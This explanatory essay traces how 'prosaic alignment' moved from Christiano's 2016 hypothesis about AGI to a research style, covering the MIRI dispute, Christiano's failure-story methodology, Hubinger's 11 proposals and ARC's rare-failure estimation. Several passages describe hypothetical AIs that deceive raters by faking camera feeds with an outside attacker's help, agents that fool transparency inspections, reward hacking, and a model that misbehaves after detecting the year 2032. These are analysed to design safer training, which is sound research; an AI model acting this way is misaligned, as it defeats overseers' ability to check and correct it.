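# How "prosaic alignment" changed from a hypothesis about AGI to a style of research

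## What does "prosaic alignment" mean, and why are there two readings?

"Prosaic alignment" is a term from AI safety research that has two meanings. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users want. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The word "prosaic" comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2016 used "prosaic AGI" for AGI built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. In the first sense, prosaic alignment is the problem of aligning prosaic AGI. Many researchers now use the phrase for hands-on safety work on existing AI models, whatever the researcher believes about how AGI will come about.

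"Prosaic alignment" can be read as "(prosaic AI) alignment", where the adjective describes the AI, or as "prosaic (AI alignment)", where it describes the work, which is ordinary and practical. Whether a mathematician who has never touched a computer can do prosaic alignment depends on the reading. On the first, the mathematician can work out on paper how people might supervise an AGI that came out of scaled-up training, and that counts because it is work on aligning prosaic AI. On the second, it doesn't count, because the phrase refers to a way of working that involves training models and testing them.

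The ambiguity is easy to miss when people shorten "prosaic AGI" to "prosaic AI". Christiano wrote about prosaic AGI, which nobody had built in 2016. Any present-day chatbot counts as prosaic AI, because its makers used known techniques, so an experiment on a chatbot is prosaic alignment under both readings. In this very common case, listeners can't tell which meaning the speaker had in mind and usually have no reason to ask. The readings differ only in unusual cases, such as the mathematician above or an engineer who runs experiments on language models but thinks they won't lead to AGI.

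Some definitions contain both meanings. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, an entry on a website for newcomers to AI risk, describes an approach that assumes AGI will come from scaling up existing techniques. It adds that "because of this assumption" the research is often concrete and empirical, with people trying out proposed methods on existing systems. This is reasonable, since today's systems are a sensible place to test ideas if AGI will resemble them. But the assumption doesn't require anyone to run experiments, as the mathematician shows, and plenty of people run them without it. A company with no view on AGI may test its chatbot because customers complain about the answers.

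### The technical vocabulary

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, sets these weights instead of a programmer. It measures the network's error on some examples, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more of it. The reward might be points in a video game, an example used in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

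AGI has no agreed threshold. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, cite definitions from two leading companies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. DeepMind's "competent AGI" only has to match the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so a system could meet DeepMind's definition well before OpenAI's. Neither definition mentions how the system works internally or how it was developed, so a prosaic AGI and an AGI based on some deep new theory would satisfy either one equally well.

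"Alignment" is the more troublesome word. Jha and colleagues count three ideals that go by the name. The first is that a system reliably does the tasks people give it. The second is that its use doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends. The third is that a powerful future system doesn't pursue its own goals against human interests. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among people worried about this third problem. The ideals can conflict. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements improves its alignment in the first sense. But someone worried about takeover may be less pleased, because the training also makes the model more competent, and a system with bad goals is more dangerous if it is competent.

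The definition of alignment given at the start uses the word "try", so it is closest to the concern about goals. Under that definition, a model that sincerely tries to do a task and fails has a competence problem, not an alignment problem. Under the task-reliability standard, the same model is misaligned because its output fell short of what the user wanted. So two people can parse "prosaic alignment" the same way and still mean different things by "alignment".

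Jha and colleagues also use "prosaic" in a way that fits neither reading. Their "prosaic view of capable AI" is a modest view of what intelligence is. On this view, a model that plays Atari games more effectively is, to that extent, more intelligent, and there is nothing further to explain. The view includes no prediction about how anyone will build AGI.

### Principled and messy AGI

The word "prosaic" makes more sense next to the rival hope of the time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wanted AGI whose designers would understand its reasoning from first principles. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* made it a central goal to design an agent that would reliably pursue a set of objectives, even in situations its programmers had never imagined. The reasoning was that without such a design, there would be no dependable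 agent to direct toward human goals.

MIRI called this line of work "highly reliable agent design". A sympathetic but sceptical outsider, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, characterised it in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* as an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete, principled and theoretically satisfying way. The problems were abstract. How should an agent assign probabilities to mathematical facts that follow from its beliefs but would take too long to derive? How should it decide when exact copies of it face the same choice, or when another agent can predict what it will do and threaten it accordingly? How can it trust a successor that has far more computing power and that it therefore cannot simulate? Ideally, the answers would fit together into a full description of an agent pursuing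 a goal in the world, with efficiency left for later.

After many conversations with MIRI, the same outsider reconstructed the case for doing this first as follows. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and past some point people may be unable to step in and correct it. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, and even a minor mistake in a system that powerful is likely to be catastrophic. The argument rests on the value of basic understanding as protection against problems nobody has thought of yet, rather than on any particular failure.

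Two game-playing programs show what kind of understanding MIRI had in mind. A classic chess program uses minimax: it looks ahead, assumes that the opponent will always choose the most damaging reply, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. A person can follow that reasoning and could in principle carry it out. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, understood its search through possible moves, the practice games it played against itself and the gradient descent that adjusted its network. They did not understand at the same level how the trained network judged one position better than another, because training had produced that judgement rather than a person writing it. Christiano wanted to know how to align a "messy" AGI, in which nearly all of the thinking was like that network's judgement.

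Part of Christiano's reasoning was that safety researchers, as a small fraction of all AI researchers, are unlikely to invent a better route to capable AI than everyone else. If they align only their own design, and it performs much worse than the mainstream product, most of the world will use the mainstream product. Christiano therefore wanted aligned systems to be competitive, meaning nearly as efficient as any other AI that people could build at the time. The natural way to achieve this is to reuse whatever makes the unaligned system work. If gradient descent made a system capable by finding weights that score well on some measure of competence, researchers should look for a training procedure that finds weights that score well on both competence and alignment.

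He also doubted that good reasoning has a tidy description. Cognition may be more like biology, which has a few large organising ideas and a lot of detail that no simple rule captures. The record of AI research gave this view some support, since systems that learned their rules from data had often beaten systems whose designers tried to write down how people think.

Christiano expected that researchers could either solve a technical problem or identify why they couldn't. In statistical learning, for example, there are good guarantees about a model's errors if the cases it is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. If the two distributions are distinguishable, these guarantees fail, because a model that generalises well and one that goes wrong on the new cases may look identical on the training data. A researcher who knows this can look for the extra assumptions needed.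 Christiano hoped that trying to align messy AI would produce either solutions or equally clear obstacles.

Despite this contrast, both camps thought that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, that such systems would by default tend to gather resources and deceive their operators, and that patching failures one at a time would leave the underlying cause in place. Both also faced the problem that training works best on tasks where people can score the answer with a reasonable amount of labour, say two weeks or less. An AGI would also have to act well on questions that can't be scored this way, and a program that excels on the scored tasks might do so for reasons that would make it act badly on the others. Christiano largely accepted that theoretical work like MIRI's could help with this problem.

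Even the distinction between "principled" and "messy" is not sharp. If someone could prove the right theorem about a messy algorithm, its messiness would hardly matter, and a principled design might contain learned components whose abilities its designers had deliberately restricted. The remaining disagreement was over whether to start from the algorithms that mainstream AI produces and find aligned versions of them, or to develop different algorithms for the purpose. This division was familiar by early 2017. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions a post on why its researchers and Christiano, by then at OpenAI, were pursuing different directions, and links to a follow-up by Jessica Taylor on the motives for MIRI's side.

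The Open Philanthropy assessment was closer to the view of Christiano, whose writing had heavily influenced it. The assessor gave MIRI's programme about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI if it matured with little other alignment research alongside it, and about 10 per cent after allowing for the alternatives. The main objection was that the assessor knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or design a real one. It seemed more promising to train systems directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, so that a very harmful decision would need a whole chain of steps that people had endorsed. These are one person's estimates, given with a warning that parts of the write-up were very likely mistaken, so they show how an informed funder saw the dispute but don't settle who was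 right.

Nobody settled the dispute by argument. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that many of the disagreements between Christiano and MIRI remained messy and imprecise. MIRI later moved away from this kind of theory. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that the work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI could conclude that the theory would arrive too late and still think that messy AGI is as hard to align as it had feared.

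### A hypothesis, a claim and a style

Three things travel under the name "prosaic alignment", and evidence for one of them can be silent about the others.

- The *construction hypothesis* is that AGI will be, or may well be, prosaic AGI. Someone holds it who expects the first AGI to be a much larger descendant of today's language models, trained in much the same way.
- The *feasibility claim* is that people can align prosaic AGI without first gaining a much deeper theory of intelligence. Someone holds it who expects improved forms of human feedback to keep such a system trying to do what its users want.
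- The *experimental style* is safety research done by training, testing and inspecting existing models. Someone practises it who trains a language model to admit ignorance and then counts how often it still bluffs.

The construction hypothesis and the feasibility claim are statements about the future, and either could turn out false. Prosaic alignment as a style of research is something people do, so it can be useful but not true or false. MIRI's researchers could take the construction hypothesis seriously and be alarmed by it because they rejected the feasibility claim. The person counting bluffs may be doing this kind of research without ever having considered either claim.

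## What did Christiano claim in 2016?

Christiano made the case for alignment researchers to work on prosaic AGI in "Prosaic AI alignment", a short blog post of 19 November 2016 that contains no experiments. In November 2018 he republished it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for people in the field, as part of *Iterated Amplification*, a series about one method of supervising powerful AI. The post appears in the opening part, where Christiano describes the problem he wanted the method to solve.

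He made five main claims:

- People could conceivably build prosaic AGI.
- The chance that they will is more than 10 per cent.
- If they built it tomorrow, they would not know how to align it.
- The experience of building it would not teach them how.
- Prosaic AGI should therefore probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. MIRI's researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably hopeless, so they could have agreed with the first four and still worked on something else. Someone who gives prosaic AGI a 15 per cent chance, and so expects AGI to need new ideas, can still accept all five.

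### What prosaic AGI would consist of

Christiano's definition required that the system use no qualitatively new ideas and be able to replicate human behaviour. He also sketched how engineers might build one. A large neural network might reproduce "fast" human cognition, the thinking people do in a moment and without effort. Engineers would connect the network to simple mechanisms such as short-term memory, long-term memory and attention, which picks out the parts of the input that matter for the task. They would then use some variant of reinforcement learning to train the whole system to think at a human level.

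The definition allows prosaic AGI to require a great deal of engineering. Christiano expected the builders to find out which approach worked, fill in many details about how to design and train powerful models, and collect experimental data. He thought that success without a new idea would itself be a surprising discovery. But he gave no test for distinguishing a qualitatively new idea from a very good refinement of an old one, which makes it harder to decide whether a later system fits the definition.

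The recipe mattered because it gave researchers a concrete way to think about what a dangerous AI system might look like, without waiting for a breakthrough. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might produce superhuman reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment, though nobody knew whether it would work.

### Why nobody would know how to align it

Christiano thought that a prosaic AGI that exceeded human ability would most likely have been trained by reinforcement learning, since he saw no way to take other methods past the human level without new ideas. A system that only learns to imitate people, for example, has no obvious way to outperform them. But reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate. Game scores and profits are easy to calculate, but nobody had a way to calculate how well an action serves what people actually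 want.

Christiano's example was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a company run entirely by software, that used reinforcement learning to maximise profit. With powerful enough learning, such a company could make and sell widgets more cheaply than its human competitors, and could also be better at influencing governments, manipulating people and extorting money. The shareholders might benefit as long as they controlled the company's computers and reward signal, and existing laws might restrain a weak version. But as AI improved, the company would become far more powerful than its owners or the police, and Christiano knew of no ready way to make it represent the shareholders' interests then.

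Christiano later accepted that a trained system need not want its reward, though the example can suggest otherwise. Reinforcement learning finds behavior that earns a lot of reward in training, and a system might behave that way without wanting the reward. To get a system that tries to carry out their wishes, the company's owners would still have to know which rewards produce one, and he thought that nobody did.

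People might instead respond with caution, by agreeing to keep powerful systems weak enough to control or not to let them act alone. Christiano worried that anyone who broke such an agreement would gain an economic advantage over those who kept it. If the systems were very powerful, a few defectors could quickly overtake an honest majority. He compared the situation to nuclear weapons. The problem would be worse if AI progress were very rapid, if international politics were tense, or if the world had a large stock of computing power that a new system could suddenly exploit.

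Christiano nevertheless thought that things would probably turn out all right, but he considered the chance of disaster unreasonably high, given how few events could do humanity permanent damage. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that failure to align AI made the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation. He admitted that he had made the figure up, and it covered only the danger from AI systems that don't try to do what people want.

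One proposal for alignment in 2016 was inverse reinforcement learning, which meant inferring what people value from their behaviour and having the AI pursue that. Another was to build a system that carries out instructions in ordinary language. Christiano objected that neither was "shovel-ready", meaning that nobody could sit down and write code for it. So researchers had a candidate program for making prosaic AGI capable but none for making it aligned.

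He did not expect the arrival of AGI to close this gap. He wrote that having the system at hand might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. He reasoned that the existing proposals hardly depended on the details that AGI's builders would discover, such as the network's exact structure or the tricks that make training stable.

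This is one of the less secure steps in the argument. It assumes that the missing ideas about alignment are different in kind from anything people learn by making systems more capable. That is doubtful for the proposal about ordinary-language instructions, because a system has to understand an instruction before it can follow it, and researchers could reasonably hope to learn a lot about how machines understand language by building better systems. Christiano could reply, correctly, that understanding what someone wants is different from trying to do it. But the step would then apply only to getting a system to try, and Christiano doesn't separately argue in the post that experience with capable systems would be useless for that.

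### Why a small probability was enough

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10 per cent because he knew of no convincing argument that it was impossible and thought learning algorithms had done surprisingly well over the previous 30 years.

He supported this with a thought experiment about a forecaster in 1990 who was forced to write down concrete ways in which an AGI might work. Christiano thought that the forecaster could easily have put 10 to 20 per cent on the same cluster of designs that he was calling prosaic in 2016. If the question had been what a prosaic AGI in particular would look like, the figure could have been 20 to 40 per cent. On this view, the broad design was already a reasonable guess a quarter of a century earlier, not just a product of the excitement of 2016. The evidence is weak because Christiano cited no real prediction from 1990, and anyone who already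 knows which methods did well will find it easy to believe that a sensible person would have picked them out.

Christiano expected work on prosaic alignment to remain useful even if AGI needed a new idea. Such an AGI would probably still use many of the same techniques as a prosaic AGI, and those techniques would be hard to align for the same reasons. For instance, a system built on a new theory of planning might still rely on a large trained network whose judgements nobody could explain. The case for prosaic alignment therefore depends less on the construction hypothesis than it first appears.

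Timing gave Christiano another reason for the same conclusion. He thought that if prosaic AGI was possible at all, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2036. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times more important if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later. The reason is diminishing returns. The later AI arrives, the more work other people will have done on the problem by then, and the less an extra hour in 2016 will matter.

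The factor of ten greatly affects priorities. Suppose a researcher gives AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years and an 80 per cent chance of arriving later. If each hour of work is ten times more valuable in the early case, the two cases have weights of 2 and 0.8, so the early case accounts for about 70 per cent of the work's expected value. Early AI is also more likely to be prosaic, since there is less time for anyone to have a fundamentally new idea. A researcher who thinks AGI will probably come late and in some unforeseen form can therefore still have good reason to prepare for prosaic AGI. But the factor of ten is only a guess from a rule of thumb. With a factor of two, the early case would account for a third of the value.

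### How much would it help to know the details in advance?

Christiano also responded to the objection that alignment research was premature in 2016 because nobody knew in detail what AGI would look like. He considered the case most favourable to the objection, in which each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment and work on the wrong one is wasted. Even then, he argued, knowing the design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design.

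Suppose that a researcher who knows the correct design produces one unit of value per hour by working on it. A researcher who doesn't know can work on the most likely design, which is correct with probability p, so each hour is worth p units on average. The ratio between the two is 1/p. If the most likely design has a probability of 40 per cent, the ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5. Advance knowledge therefore makes the work at most two and a half times as productive, and someone without it can get the same expected benefit by working two and a half times as long. The advantage is smaller if some of the work is useful for more than one design.

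The bound applies to the average outcome. In the example, the researcher has a 60 per cent chance of getting nothing, and Christiano acknowledged, in reply to a reader, that an unlucky bet could have far less impact than the average. A group can avoid this by spreading its effort. Suppose there are ten researchers and three possible designs, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. If all ten work on the most likely design, the expected number doing useful work is four. If they split four, three and three, the expected number falls to 3.4, but at least three are certain to be working on the correct design. The objection that research is premature fails either way, because not knowing the correct design reduces the expected amount of useful work by only a modest factor.

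The disadvantage of starting alignment work without knowing how AGI will be built depends on how many design details matter. Suppose that alignment depends on three separate design choices, each with a likeliest option at 40 per cent, and that a mistake about any one of them ruins the work. The chance of guessing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, so the disadvantage could be up to nearly 16 times. Christiano argued that the details most likely to be critical are large-scale decisions about the system's architecture, which have relatively few options. For example, his imaginary forecaster of 1990, who gave 20 to 40 per cent to the right cluster of designs, could have started alignment work at a disadvantage of between 2.5 and 5 times compared with someone who knew the answer.

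The calculation also assumes that the correct design is on the list. That is fair for prosaic AGI, which by definition requires no fundamentally new idea, but the bound doesn't apply if AGI comes from an idea that nobody has had yet. The bound covers only the value of knowing which design people will build, and leaves out the value of having the finished system, which researchers could test to discover problems they had not thought to look for. For the value of having the system, Christiano had only his estimate that people would work several times more efficiently.

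### What if the task is infeasible?

MIRI's researchers, among others, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. If so, making it the main focus of the field would seem a waste of effort. Christiano replied that nobody could be confident of this. Showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. He compared this to showing that nobody can break into a particular computer system. The existing arguments for infeasibility were nowhere near that standard.

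He also thought that proof that prosaic AGI could not feasibly be aligned would be valuable. If it couldn't, researchers would be unable to catch up on alignment after someone had built it, and preventing a catastrophe would depend on developers agreeing to hold back. Very strong evidence of this would change what researchers worked on, and he thought AI researchers would probably need such evidence before they seriously considered a different way of building AI. On this view, a failed research effort can still be worthwhile if people come to understand why it failed.

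In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano gave a fuller version of this reply and distinguished mild from severe negative results. A mild result would be that no single procedure can turn every AI system, however sophisticated, into an equally sophisticated aligned one. He did not find that especially damning, since a procedure might still work nearly all the time. A severe result would be that any AGI built by extending existing techniques will kill everyone. Even then, he had some hope that people would choose not to build it, particularly if the evidence could convince a broad group. Developers who are proceeding by trial and error may carry on if they hear only that their approach might fail, but a clear argument that it cannot work is harder to ignore.

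Christiano's argument is a strong case against giving up on aligning prosaic AGI. Few people had tried by 2016, and the effort required was small compared with what was at stake. A researcher who put the chance of success at only one in five would still have had good reason to try.

The difficulty of proving that a task is impossible is poor evidence that the task is possible, so it gives little reason for optimism. Pessimists need only predict that somebody will build AGI before anybody finds a solution, and a person can be 80 per cent confident of this without having examined every conceivable method. Christiano attributed this kind of forecast to MIRI, whose researchers he described as thinking that alignment was "probably" infeasible and that AGI would be dangerous if it came before a deeper understanding.

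The comparison with computer security also raises a problem for claims that an AGI is safe. Because it's so hard to show that nobody can break into a system, careful engineers assume that somebody can until they have strong evidence otherwise. A developer who says an AGI will never act against its users is also making a claim about every possible circumstance, and by Christiano's own standard, that claim needs at least as much support as MIRI's did.

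Another difficulty is that the research might produce neither a solution nor a proof that the problem is impossible. Christiano expected one or the other because of his experience with algorithms. He told AI Impacts that few cleanly stated algorithmic problems stay open after ten years of serious work. One exception he mentioned was factoring large numbers, where progress has come through many small improvements. He conceded that messier problems are less likely to be impossible and more likely to need a great deal of work. Alignment could easily be one of these. Some possible program is presumably an aligned AGI as efficient as any rival, so a proof that none exists is unlikely, but that program might take much longer to find than an unaligned one.

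To get around this, Christiano proposed looking for narrower negative results. If researchers could show that a particular line of AI development leads to systems that nobody can align at a reasonable extra cost, people could avoid that line or take special precautions with it. Such a result would be easier to get than a general proof, but it would have less force, because a developer could switch to a slightly different method and hope the result no longer applied.

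### What Christiano did not claim

Christiano claimed only that AGI may well be prosaic, which is the weaker form of the construction hypothesis. His figure of "more than 10 per cent" is a lower limit, and he designed his argument to hold even if the true figure was not much higher. He was more guarded about the feasibility claim, arguing only that nobody should be confident that it was false.

Christiano also did not call alignment easy. He considered the possibility because a very easy problem would not need years of preparation. He answered that, in that case, researchers should be able to solve it quickly, or at least find a candidate solution, and then move on. This answer doesn't cover the case where alignment is easy for people who have an AGI to experiment on but hard for everyone before them. To exclude that case, he needed his separate claim that building AGI would not teach anyone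 how to align it. By 2019 he was giving odds of about two to one that there was a serious problem at all, again warning that the numbers were invented.

Christiano used "prosaic" to describe the ideas behind a system, not its abilities. He worried most about systems that surpassed people. A prosaic AGI in his sense could run companies better than any human manager without using any idea that would surprise a machine-learning researcher of 2016.

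Finally, Christiano did not equate the work with running experiments. When he explained why the existing proposals were not ready for use, he wrote that people would need "some good ideas before you even knew what experiments to run". The immediate task was to think of an approach that might work for any plausible version of prosaic AGI, and much of that could be done on paper. In the AI Impacts interview, he gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve the problem on paper in advance. His post also recommended "working with a concrete model that we have available now". In context, "model" means a picture of how an AGI might work, though readers today may take the sentence as advice to run tests on a language model.

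Five months earlier, Christiano had co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which is much closer to what many people now call prosaic alignment. It lists five practical research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of real AI systems. One is how to stop a system from causing damage as a side effect of its task, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Another is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended. An engineer can work on problems like these without any opinion about AGI.

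## What did the first research on prosaic AGI look like?

Nobody had a prosaic AGI to test, so early research on how to align one was largely theoretical. Christiano was open to experiments. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Engineers could run RLHF on existing systems, but they couldn't directly test whether it would still work on a system that understood the world far better than the people rating its outputs.

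### Looking for a story in which the method fails

*My research methodology* (2021) explains how Christiano worked on that question. He called an AI system "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding this depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they tend to learn and how they change as they grow. Christiano wanted a training method that would work however those facts turned out. He proposed a method, then tried to tell a plausible story in which it produced an egregiously misaligned system. If he found such a story, he repaired the method or discarded it. He also discarded methods that would leave the aligned system unable to compete with unaligned ones.

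A story only had to be consistent with everything Christiano knew about the world, even if it was unlikely. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how compelling a story had to be before Christiano went back to looking for a new method. Christiano replied that he treated a story as plausible until someone showed that it wasn't.

His first example is an AI that sees through cameras and controls motors. Engineers train one network to predict what the cameras will show after a series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate how good each future looks, and a second network learns to predict their ratings. To act, the AI searches through possible plans and carries out one whose predicted video should get a high rating.

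Suppose the AI's job is to design a computing cluster, and people judge the design by the speed tests they see on a screen. An honest plan produces a somewhat faster cluster and a fairly good video. But the prediction network models computers more accurately than the raters do, so the search can also find a plan in which the AI changes some configuration files, opening a security hole that no rater would recognise, and then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attacker corrupts the speed tests, and perhaps the camera feeds too. The predicted video now shows a spectacularly fast cluster and nothing suspicious, so this plan gets a higher rating than any honest one, and the AI carries it out.

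Every part of this system works as intended. The first network correctly predicts what the cameras would show, and the second correctly predicts how people would rate the video. Making either network more accurate therefore wouldn't help, and a better first network might find more ways to fake the picture. The AI gathers resources because it needs them to keep the faked picture convincing, even though its designers never gave it a desire for power.

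Christiano thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and might take a long time to appear. He still considered the story enough to show that human ratings alone couldn't handle the worst case.

An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Christiano then looked for a story in which the assistants fail. Gradient descent might give the prediction network a model of the world that includes what code is running on a computer no camera can see. If nobody can break that process of discovery into smaller steps for the assistants to repeat, the assistants may have no way to get that information. People who refuse to use the network will fall behind competitors who do, but using it brings back the problem of faked videos.

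Christiano's next repair, which he called imitative generalisation, was to search only for models of the world that a person could understand with help. As a possible counterexample, he imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads future camera images from the simulation, without connecting the atoms to anything people care about. This turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But the same problem arose in a less extreme case, where the AI reasons in concepts unfamiliar to people, so he went back to improving or replacing the method.

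### Christiano's odds, and why he also wanted experiments

Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. He admitted that this estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that theoretical computer science has a good record of settling its problems, which he had also cited to AI Impacts in 2019. Another was that modern machine learning relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales, so alignment might rely on such algorithms too. If he failed, he hoped at least to find simple cases in which misalignment seemed inevitable.

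The comparison with computer science is only partly convincing. Christiano acknowledged that nobody can specify a story about the whole world as precisely as a theorist can specify the network of points and lines that makes an algorithm run slowly. He pointed out that cryptography also began with informal stories, about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret, and developed precise definitions of security later. But Christiano was still hoping that a precise problem lay behind his own stories.

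Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, also disputed Christiano's starting intuition. An early version of the post described egregious misalignment as an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that people should be able to avoid whatever the facts about neural networks. Yudkowsky objected that it was the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody could yet sketch code that would avoid it. Christiano changed the wording but defended the idea by comparing misalignment to a malicious file that, when unzipped, lets a stranger record everything someone types. This is a serious failure, and careful programmers should be able to prevent it without learning any new facts about compression. Insecure software is still common, though, so the analogy supports the hope that a solution exists but doesn't show that anyone will find it before they need it.

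Christiano didn't expect theoretical work to be enough. Even if nobody could describe how a method would fail, there would be no proof that it was safe, and experiments could still reveal a failure nobody had imagined. Some questions also need measurement. An argument might show that an aligned system costs only a limited amount more than an unaligned one, but developers would care whether it cost 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much. He expected that there would eventually be orders of magnitude more applied work than theoretical work.

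Christiano also wanted the experiments to start at once, as Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed for language models the same year. He thought researchers needed practice at making alignment techniques work, and he gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. He had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going. When he returned to it, he stressed that this was not because he had decided the existing algorithms weren't ready.

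### Judging 11 proposals by argument

A year earlier, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, had used argument to compare a whole range of methods. Evan Hubinger was then a research fellow at MIRI, whose researchers mostly doubted that anyone could align prosaic AGI. Yet all 11 proposals were for building advanced AI with current machine learning. Hubinger deliberately left out the option of finding a fundamentally different approach to AI, and judged each proposal by four tests:

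- *Outer alignment*: if the system really pursued the objective it was trained on, would people like the result?
- *Inner alignment*: will training produce a system that pursues that objective, and not some other goal that leads to the same behaviour during training?
- *Training competitiveness*: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train the system this way without losing the lead?
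- *Performance competitiveness*: could the finished system do the work that people want AGI to do?

Christiano's camera-faking AI fails the outer alignment test because it pursues exactly what its designers asked for, a future that looks good on video. The two competitiveness tests are there because building nothing would be perfectly safe but useless, since other people would keep building AI.

The first proposal on the list combines reinforcement learning with transparency tools, which are methods for examining what happens inside a network. Developers would train AI agents together in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and acceptance of human correction, hoping to reproduce whatever made humans cooperative during evolution. Before releasing a trained agent, they would inspect its network and try to provoke the agent into bad behaviour.

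Whether this proposal is outer aligned depends on which behaviour earns the most reward in the long run, which is hard to predict in a complicated environment with many agents. An agent might follow instructions because it accepts human authority, or because it expects obedience to bring it more resources. The agents might also learn to cooperate with each other but not with people, just as people might not cooperate with aliens.

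For inner alignment, the proposal relies on the inspection. If the developers find something wrong, they can throw the agent away and start again. Hubinger thought they could plausibly catch an agent that had learned a stand-in for the intended goal, such as one that wants to be thanked because honest agents in its environment were always thanked, but would probably miss one that was actively trying to fool their tools. To prevent that, they would need to build the checks into the training so that deception never developed.

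Training an agent with reinforcement learning could be expensive, because the agent has to act repeatedly in a detailed environment, whereas a language model can learn from existing text. But the expense wouldn't matter if reinforcement learning were the only way to get powerful AI. The agent's performance depends on whether developers can reward every ability they want, from making decisions to answering questions. For example, an AGI that never needed to learn anything new in training might be poor at learning on the job.

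Hubinger's verdict on this proposal is therefore a set of conditions, which is useful because arguments of this kind can distinguish between proposals that look almost identical. Two other proposals on the list both use imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate those answers, and the process repeats with the improved model. In one, the overseers inspect the model from time to time, while in the other their assessment becomes part of the training.

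The blog version of Hubinger's comparison concludes that the two approaches should have much the same outer alignment and performance but could differ on inner alignment. Occasional inspection might come too late, after a model has learned to hide its intentions. Constant pressure during training could steer the model away from deception before it starts, but could also teach it to pass the inspection without being safe. This difference would have been hard to detect in experiments on the models of 2020, because it matters most when a model can deceive its inspectors. But Hubinger couldn't determine by argument alone how well the transparency tools would work or whether powerful AI needed reinforcement learning.

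### The Alignment Research Center

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions its reputation for being "unusually theoretical and abstract". ARC's researchers reject an algorithm if they can see any plausible way it could eventually fail, which lets them rule out most ideas without writing code. ARC admits on its website that they may therefore miss methods that work only because of some helpful structure in real models.

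In 2025 ARC turned to the more specific problem of estimating a network's behaviour without relying on random tests. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it. The disaster might also become much more common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

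Understanding how a model works can greatly reduce the number of runs needed for such an estimate. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, and random testing would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to measure it. A researcher who knows about the three conditions can measure each one with about a million runs, or three million in total, and multiply the three probabilities. ARC doesn't expect people to understand the structure of a large network in this way. It hopes to write the explanation in a formal language that an algorithm can use, even if the explanation is as long as the network and just as hard for people to understand.

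ARC published its main result so far in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which has Christiano as a joint senior author, studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The researchers set the weights at random and estimated the network's average output for random inputs drawn from a bell curve. The usual method is to run many inputs through the network and average the outputs.

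With a single unit, it's easy to see how to avoid this. If its total input follows a standard bell curve and the unit replaces negative values with zero, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from running 10,000 random inputs through the unit would typically be off by about 0.006.

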